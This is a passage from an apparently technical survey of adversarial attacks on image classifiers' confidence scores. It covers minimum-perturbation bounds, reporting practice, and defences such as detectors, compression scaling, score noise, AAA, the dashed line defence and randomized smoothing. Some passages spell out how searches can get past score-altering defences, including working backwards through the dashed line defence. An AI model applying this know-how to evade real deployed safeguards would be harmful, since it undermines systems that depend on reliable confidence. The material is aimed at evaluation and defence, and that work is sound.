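The size of any change that passes these checks is an *upper bound* on the minimum size. Further searching can only lower this bound. A *lower bound* requires proof that no change below a given size works, and failed searches don't provide that proof, however many are run.

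Carlini and colleagues obtained both bounds with a *verifier*, a program that takes a network's weights and either proves that no input within a given distance gets a chosen label or returns an input that does. They started with zero as the lower bound and the attack's distance as the upper bound. They gave the verifier a distance between the two, moved one bound according to its answer, and repeated this until the bounds were 0.001 apart.

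| Network and distance | Searches completed | Attack's average distance | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The changes the attack found were on average within about 12% of the minimum size, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Although the network had fewer than 100 hidden units, more than half of the searches on the ordinary version ran out of time.

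Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks came closer, finding distances that were on average 4.1% longer than the minimum for handwritten digits and 2.2% longer for CIFAR-10. These networks were also tiny, with at most about 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages exclude the 12% and 16% of examples for which the exact solver couldn't prove an optimum, and the experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an attack exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

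Both comparisons used attacks that had full access to the model and aimed to change the label. The gap could well be larger for a black-box search with an uncertainty target, but these studies didn't measure it. The verifier could be adapted to some uncertainty targets. With two classes, for example, a confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a difference of 1.39 between the raw scores, so the verifier could check for that difference instead of a new label.

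For larger networks, *bound propagation* gives faster but looser answers. It computes a range of possible values at each layer in turn, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the raw-score gap for all inputs within a budget. If that bound is above the target gap, no underconfidence attack within the budget can succeed. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) finds that one popular version becomes extremely loose on large networks, and introduces a method whose bounds are closer to the results of attacks. *FocusBranch* (2026) computes such bounds for changes to a few pixels.

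The upper bound can be loose too. According to *E-Globe* (2026), projected gradient descent (PGD) often missed the smallest gap by more than 0.2 on CIFAR-10 images, while the paper's own optimiser came within 0.005. All these tools need the network's weights. A black-box searcher can get a lower bound for a large network only if the network's owner supplies one, for instance through a certified defence.

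*Monotone* models are an exception. An example is a loan model in which more income never lowers the probability of approval. Setting each feature in turn to its most favourable value is enough to rule out every change to a single feature. With 20 features this takes 20 queries, and ruling out every pair takes another 190. If all 210 fail to raise the probability of approval to 0.80, at least three features have to change. With 1,000 features the same proof takes 500,500 queries.

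Blanc and colleagues give a more efficient algorithm for monotone models. Its query count grows only with the logarithm of the number of features if few features can change the answer at any one input. The algorithm works for any yes-or-no question with a monotone answer, such as whether the probability of approval is at least 0.80. Whether entropy is above a threshold doesn't qualify, because entropy rises and then falls as that probability increases.

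### Summary numbers that mislead

Query counts should exclude inputs that already meet the target, because including them can make a search look faster than it is. ResNet-50 was already nearly certain about many CIFAR-100 images, and the overconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues took a median of one query against it, compared with about 510 against the Vision Transformer (ViT).

Raising confidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in four of the six tests by Obadinma and colleagues, because it brought confidence closer to accuracy. A lower ECE can hide harm. If 40 of 1,000 predictions are wrong and the confidence of those 40 is raised from 0.60 to 0.95, mean confidence rises by only 0.014, but a system that accepts every prediction above 0.90 now accepts all 40 mistakes. Reporting confidence separately for correct and wrong predictions would expose this.

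Averaging the length of change over successful searches alone favours methods that fail on hard inputs, as *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Suppose method A solves six easy inputs out of ten, each with a change of length 1. Method B matches A on those six and solves the other four with changes of length 4. B's average is 2.2 and A's is 1, although B did at least as well on every input. A fairer summary gives the share of all attempted inputs solved within each distance.

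The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can rise even when errors fall at the coverage a system uses. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an ensemble using surrogates of the same architecture, raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the AURC, but the smaller budget caused slightly more errors for a system that answers more than 45% of inputs. Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so a tester who raises the budget should keep the earlier results wherever they are more damaging. The most useful figure is the selective risk at the coverage the real system uses.

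Comparisons between methods also need equal query limits. Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 queries in total. If an attack needs a fixed limit on the size of the change, they use ten search steps to find the smallest limit at which it succeeds, and shorten each run so that the total stays the same.

### What to report

Results can vary a lot between training runs of the same model. Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 701 queries over three training runs to raise the ViT's confidence from 0.90 on Caltech-101, with a standard deviation of 519. A tester who owns the model should therefore repeat the experiment with several trained copies, though an outsider can only repeat the search with different random seeds.

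A report should also say where its results stop applying. Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that their attack needs full access, must be computed separately for each input and doesn't transfer between models. They also decline to claim that their results on one defence hold for models they didn't test.

The table shows what a complete report might contain, using an invented test of 500 images.

| Item | Example |
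|---|---|
| Access | Class probabilities, each averaged over 30 dropout passes |
| Measure and target | Confidence in the original label, lowered to 0.80 or less |
| Distance | $\ell_2$, measured on the saved 8-bit file |
| Budget | At most 1.0 allowed, 0.43 used on average |
| Queries | Limit of 2,000 per image, median of 410, including shrinking and final checks |
| Already at target | 22 images, excluded from all other figures |
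| Failures | 37 of the remaining 478 images |
| Label changes | 3 of the 441 successful images changed label in at least one of ten fresh readings, and count as unstable |
| Final score | Mean confidence of 0.79, from 300 fresh passes per image |
| Repeats | Five search seeds, with success rates from 90% to 94%; the counts above are from the first |
| Minimality | Upper bounds only, after bisection and three restarts |

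## Protecting an uncertainty estimate

A model's owner can try to detect altered inputs, change how the model produces its confidence scores, make searches harder, or prove a limit on how far the scores can move. Several of these defences work by making the published score less informative, so honest users also learn less from it.

### Detecting altered inputs

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors of adversarial examples on ResNet-50. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates, at each layer of the network, how many independent directions an input's neighbours spread out in. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the input's internal representation is from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread within classes. *SpectralDefense* examines the spatial frequencies in the image. The table gives each detector's AUC on CIFAR-100, the percentage chance that it rates an attacked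 image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Random search: label change | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Gradient: label change | Under-confidence | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |

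Every detector did worse on the calibration attacks, partly because the calibration version of Square Attack leaves out the striped starting pattern, which a frequency detector should find easily. The random-search overconfidence attack also took a median of one query, so at least half of its images contained at most one altered square. The gradient version changed much more of each image, and the detectors caught it far more often.

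Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms. Mahalanobis distance classified 80.5% of images correctly in the underconfidence test. If it is equally accurate on clean and attacked images, and one input in a thousand is an attack, then among 100,000 inputs it would catch about 80 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 19,500 clean images.

A person would probably not do better by looking at heatmaps of the regions the network relied on, because Obadinma and colleagues found that the heatmaps hardly changed under attack.

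### Recalibration and adversarial training

Obadinma and colleagues also ran the maximum miscalibration attack against models with various defences. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack. The accuracy and the ECE before the attack are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, GTSRB | ViT, CIFAR-100 |
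|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 |
| Splines | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.405 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 |
| AAA (alters the scores) | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 |
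| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration before the attack but hardly helped afterwards. The attack makes the top two classes equally probable, and they remain so at any temperature, so confidence stays at 0.5 or below. A variant chooses each image's temperature according to the attack the image appears to have undergone. Its ECE was still 0.617 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, partly because it often failed to identify the attack.

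The spline method fits a smooth curve that converts confidence into the accuracy observed on separate data. It was the worst defence in one column and among the better ones in two others. On Caltech-101 and GTSRB, even low-confidence predictions are usually right, so the fitted curve may itself have raised their confidence.

*Adversarial training* replaces the training images with attacked versions. For ResNet-50, this took 15 attack steps per batch, about 16 gradient computations instead of one, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine percentage points. Obadinma and colleagues also trained models on their own under- and overconfidence attacks. These models kept more accuracy but had a higher ECE after the attack in all four columns. The training examples came from the gradient version of the attack, which was often weaker than random search, so the models may have had too little to learn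 from.

Later papers report more favourable results for adversarial training. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) trains on examples that the model labels correctly but with low confidence, and reports an effective defence against underconfidence attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) concludes that adversarially trained models resist attacks on their calibration. It also notes that ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

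A classifier that resists an attack on its confidence scores may still have had poor scores before the attack. Obadinma and colleagues tested three models from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers. The attack raised ECE by only 0.02 to 0.03 in two of them, but both started with an ECE of about 0.19 and were right only 62% to 64% of the time.

### Compression scaling

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of their six set-ups. It assumes that the classifier is accurate, so that most of the harm comes from lowered confidence. It divides the confidence range into three or four bins and maps them, in order, onto the highest of 15 equal bins. With three bins, the map from the old confidence $p$ to the new one is a straight line:

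$$p' = 0.8 + 0.2\,p$$

The method raises a confidence of 0.50 to 0.90 and one of 0.95 to 0.99. For each input, it finds the temperature that produces the new confidence, so the label doesn't change.

This limits ECE by construction. A correct prediction can now be at most 0.2 away from certainty, so for accuracy $q$, ECE can't exceed $0.2q + (1-q)$, or 0.296 at an accuracy of 0.88. But even a constant score can have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE after an attack doesn't show that the scores still contain information about individual images.

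Obadinma and colleagues answer that much of the ranking survives, because raising confidence is slow and wrong predictions may stay near the bottom. A user could then still reject the least confident share of the predictions. Their own results suggest otherwise. Let $c$ and $w$ be the mean confidence of correct and wrong predictions after the attack, without compression. The overall mean confidence is $qc + (1-q)w$. The average error per prediction is $q(1-c) + (1-q)w$, and ECE can't exceed it. Adding the two, and using the published ECE and mean confidence for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, gives

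$$q + 2(1-q)\,w \ \ge\ 0.606 + 0.502$$

The attack largely reversed the confidence ranking of correct and wrong predictions. With $q = 0.881$, the wrong predictions had a mean confidence of at least 0.95 and the correct ones at most 0.44. For the Vision Transformer (ViT), the figures were at least 0.86 and at most 0.40.

Compression can't repair this, because rescaling confidence along an upward-sloping straight line preserves every ranking and so leaves the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) unchanged. A clinic that refers scans with confidence below 0.6 would never refer a scan after compression. If it raised its threshold to 0.92, it would refer the same scans as before. The objection that compression hides uncertainty is therefore correct for any system with a fixed threshold, and a system that adjusts its threshold gains nothing from compression.

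The published results also raise two doubts about the test. First, the search probably used the uncompressed scores. The median search took 39 queries with compression and 41.5 without, but compressed confidence is at least 0.8, which means a margin of at least 0.6, so a search using the compressed scores could never have reached its stopping margin of 0.01. Second, the formula predicts an ECE of 0.217 after the attack, close to the measured 0.218, but it predicts at least 0.10 before the attack, about twice the published 0.051.

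### Hiding, rounding or adding noise to scores

A service can stop returning confidence scores, but honest users then lose them, and a searcher can still use a surrogate or follow the decision boundary. Hiding the score also achieves little if the service's behaviour reveals it. For example, if a lender tells applicants only whether their file was approved automatically or sent to manual review, a label-only method can search for the confidence threshold between those outcomes as it would for a change of label.

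Rounding confidence to two decimals changes the value an honest user sees by at most 0.005. It defeats finite differences with small steps, but a searcher can use larger steps.

Random noise does more harm to honest users. Khan and colleagues add normal noise to each returned probability and choose its size to limit how often the top class changes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top two probabilities differ by a margin $m$, the two classes swap with probability $\Phi(-m/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a photograph with 0.48 for cat and 0.42 for dog would be labelled "dog" about 20% of the time, while one with a margin of 0.83 would almost never change. The noise therefore mainly changes the label when the top two classes are close, which is when the user most needs a reliable score.

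A searcher can reduce the noise by averaging the answers to repeated queries. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the defence still lowered the success of the finite-difference attack ZOO when the attacker averaged and ran twice as many iterations, but an attacker with the model's gradient could overcome it by averaging over a small number of samples. The service could make its noise depend on the input so that identical queries always get the same answer, but a searcher could then average over copies that differ by one brightness level.

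### Spotting a search in progress

A search sends many nearly identical inputs, so a service can store a compact fingerprint of each query and flag an account whose queries are too similar. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that such detection limits how many queries attackers can make, which forces them to use their queries efficiently.

The searcher can respond by spreading queries over several accounts or by running most of the search on a surrogate model, as the Attack on Confidence Estimation does. Honest use can also look like a search, since an applicant trying several loan amounts or a camera submitting consecutive frames sends similar queries. The service also has to keep records of what people submitted, which may be a privacy problem.

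### Returning misleading scores

Some defences alter the scores to send the search in the wrong direction without changing the label. The simplest version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the margin's direction of change within each one. When the true margin falls slightly, the displayed margin rises, so the search discards a useful change to the input.

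Javeri and colleagues' *gradient confusion defence* computes how the raw scores change with the input. It then searches for altered probabilities that make the margin appear to fall in a different direction from the true one. The defence is deterministic, so repeating a query gives no new information. The table shows how often three attacks changed the label of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries. The last column gives the average total change in the returned probabilities, measured on ImageNet.

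| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits | Change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Noise added to the input | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 0.11 |
| Noise added to the raw scores | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% | 0.26 |
| Random scaling of the raw scores | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 0.33 |
| AAA | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 0.58 |

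Gradient confusion was the best defence against two of the attacks and close to the best against the third, but it distorted the probabilities most. It altered them for all 1,000 ImageNet images in this measurement. A total change of 0.58 in the probabilities can move confidence by up to 0.29, for example from 0.90 to 0.61, which could mislead an honest user as much as a successful underconfidence attack. The defence also adds about 15% to the computing time.

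It is unclear why gradient confusion works so well. On CIFAR-10, the displayed direction averaged only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. For small random steps, an angle of that size makes about 15% of accept-or-reject decisions wrong, which seems too few to lower Square Attack's success from 99.4% to 30.7%. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause.

Their adaptive attacks were also weak. One averages ten repeated queries, which doesn't help against a defence without randomness. The other exploits patterns in the defence and succeeded on 30.1% of ImageNet images with a ViT, compared with 33.8% for the unmodified Square Attack. A search designed for this defence might do considerably better.

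### The dashed line defence

Fu and colleagues show that a searcher can easily adapt to AAA. When the search stops making progress, it starts accepting changes that worsen the displayed score, and it switches back when it gets stuck again. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 after Square Attack, with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the model originally classified correctly.

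| Search rule | No defence | AAA, simplest version | AAA, wave-shaped version | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept improvements only | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Sometimes accept worse scores | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse scores less and less often | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Their own *dashed line defence* tries to mislead the search in both directions. It divides the gap between the two highest raw scores into intervals of length 6, and each interval into thin strips. If the true gap is $r$ above the start of its interval, the displayed gap is $1.8 + 0.7r$ above the start in half of the strips and $1.8 - 0.3r$ in the others. For a model with two classes, this gives:

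| True gap | Displayed gap | True confidence | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 3.83 | 0.948 | 0.979 |
| 2.80 | 0.96 | 0.943 | 0.723 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| 2.60 | 1.02 | 0.931 | 0.735 |

A search for lower confidence gets stuck when it reaches a true gap of 2.80, because every smaller gap in the interval appears to give higher confidence. No search rule in the test lowered the model's accuracy below 60.9%.

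Honest users can't trust the displayed confidence score, because a near tie gets 0.86 and a prediction with a true confidence of 0.997 can get 0.51.

The defence also has a weakness that none of the four search rules exploits. A searcher who knows the constants can tell which formula the service used and reverse it, because the displayed gap is at least 1.8 above the start of the interval in one kind of strip and at most 1.8 above it in the other. For example, a displayed gap of 0.96 must come from a true gap of (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.80. The searcher can calculate the displayed gap whenever a service returns probabilities, since it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest. Keeping the constants secret would help only until somebody worked them out from enough scores. But the owner could give them to trusted users, who could then recover the true confidence.

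### Searches that ignore the scores

Defences that alter only the scores do nothing against the Attack on Confidence Estimation, which does not use them. Fu and colleagues likewise say that their defence neither helps nor hinders label-only attacks. All the tests of gradient confusion and the dashed line defence measured label changes, so it is unknown how well these defences protect confidence itself.

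An owner who alters the published scores can keep the true ones for internal decisions. A clinic, for example, could base referrals on the true confidence while outside users see a rounded or distorted one. The defence then wouldn't distort the clinic's referrals, but a perturbation made on a surrogate model would still change the true score.

### Guaranteed limits on confidence

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. The service adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that this label stays the same for any perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below a computable bound. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed a correct label for 49% of images against any perturbation with a norm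 below 0.5.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the idea to confidence, which here means the average over the noisy copies. Suppose that average is $g$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. After any perturbation of length $R$, the new average is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the upper limit has a plus sign in place of the minus. With $g = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the limits are:

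| Length of the perturbation | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The limits also bound the original input's smoothed confidence when an attacker may have changed the input before it was received. If the change was at most 0.10, the original's smoothed confidence must have been between 0.81 and 0.95.

A tighter version uses the whole distribution of the copies' scores. It applies the simple formula to the share of copies above each confidence level and adds up the results. If every copy scores exactly 0.90, the tighter version's lower limit at a distance of 0.25 stays close to 0.90. The simple formula gives a lower limit of 0.61, because it also has to cover cases where some copies score 1 and others score 0.

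These guarantees cover only small perturbations. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05, as the random searches could do, gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 19.4. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness level.

Smoothing is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. Obadinma and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify 100 CIFAR-100 images before and after their attacks. The guaranteed lower limits on confidence did not differ much between the original and attacked images, though the margins of error were very wide. Average certified accuracy was 74% on the original images, 76% after the overconfidence attack and 59% after the underconfidence attack.

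### Guaranteed limits on calibration

Limits on individual confidence scores can be combined into a limit on calibration error for a whole data set. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts from inputs whose label is guaranteed not to change and whose confidence is guaranteed to stay within known limits. *Certified calibration* then bounds the worst calibration error an attacker could cause by moving each score within its limits.

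Even narrow limits on confidence scores can allow a large calibration error. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.80, and 80 are correct, so its ECE is zero. If each score is guaranteed to stay between 0.70 and 0.90, the worst attack lowers the correct predictions to 0.70 and raises the wrong ones to 0.90. The ECE is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42. An attacker would have to know which predictions are wrong to cause this much error, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.
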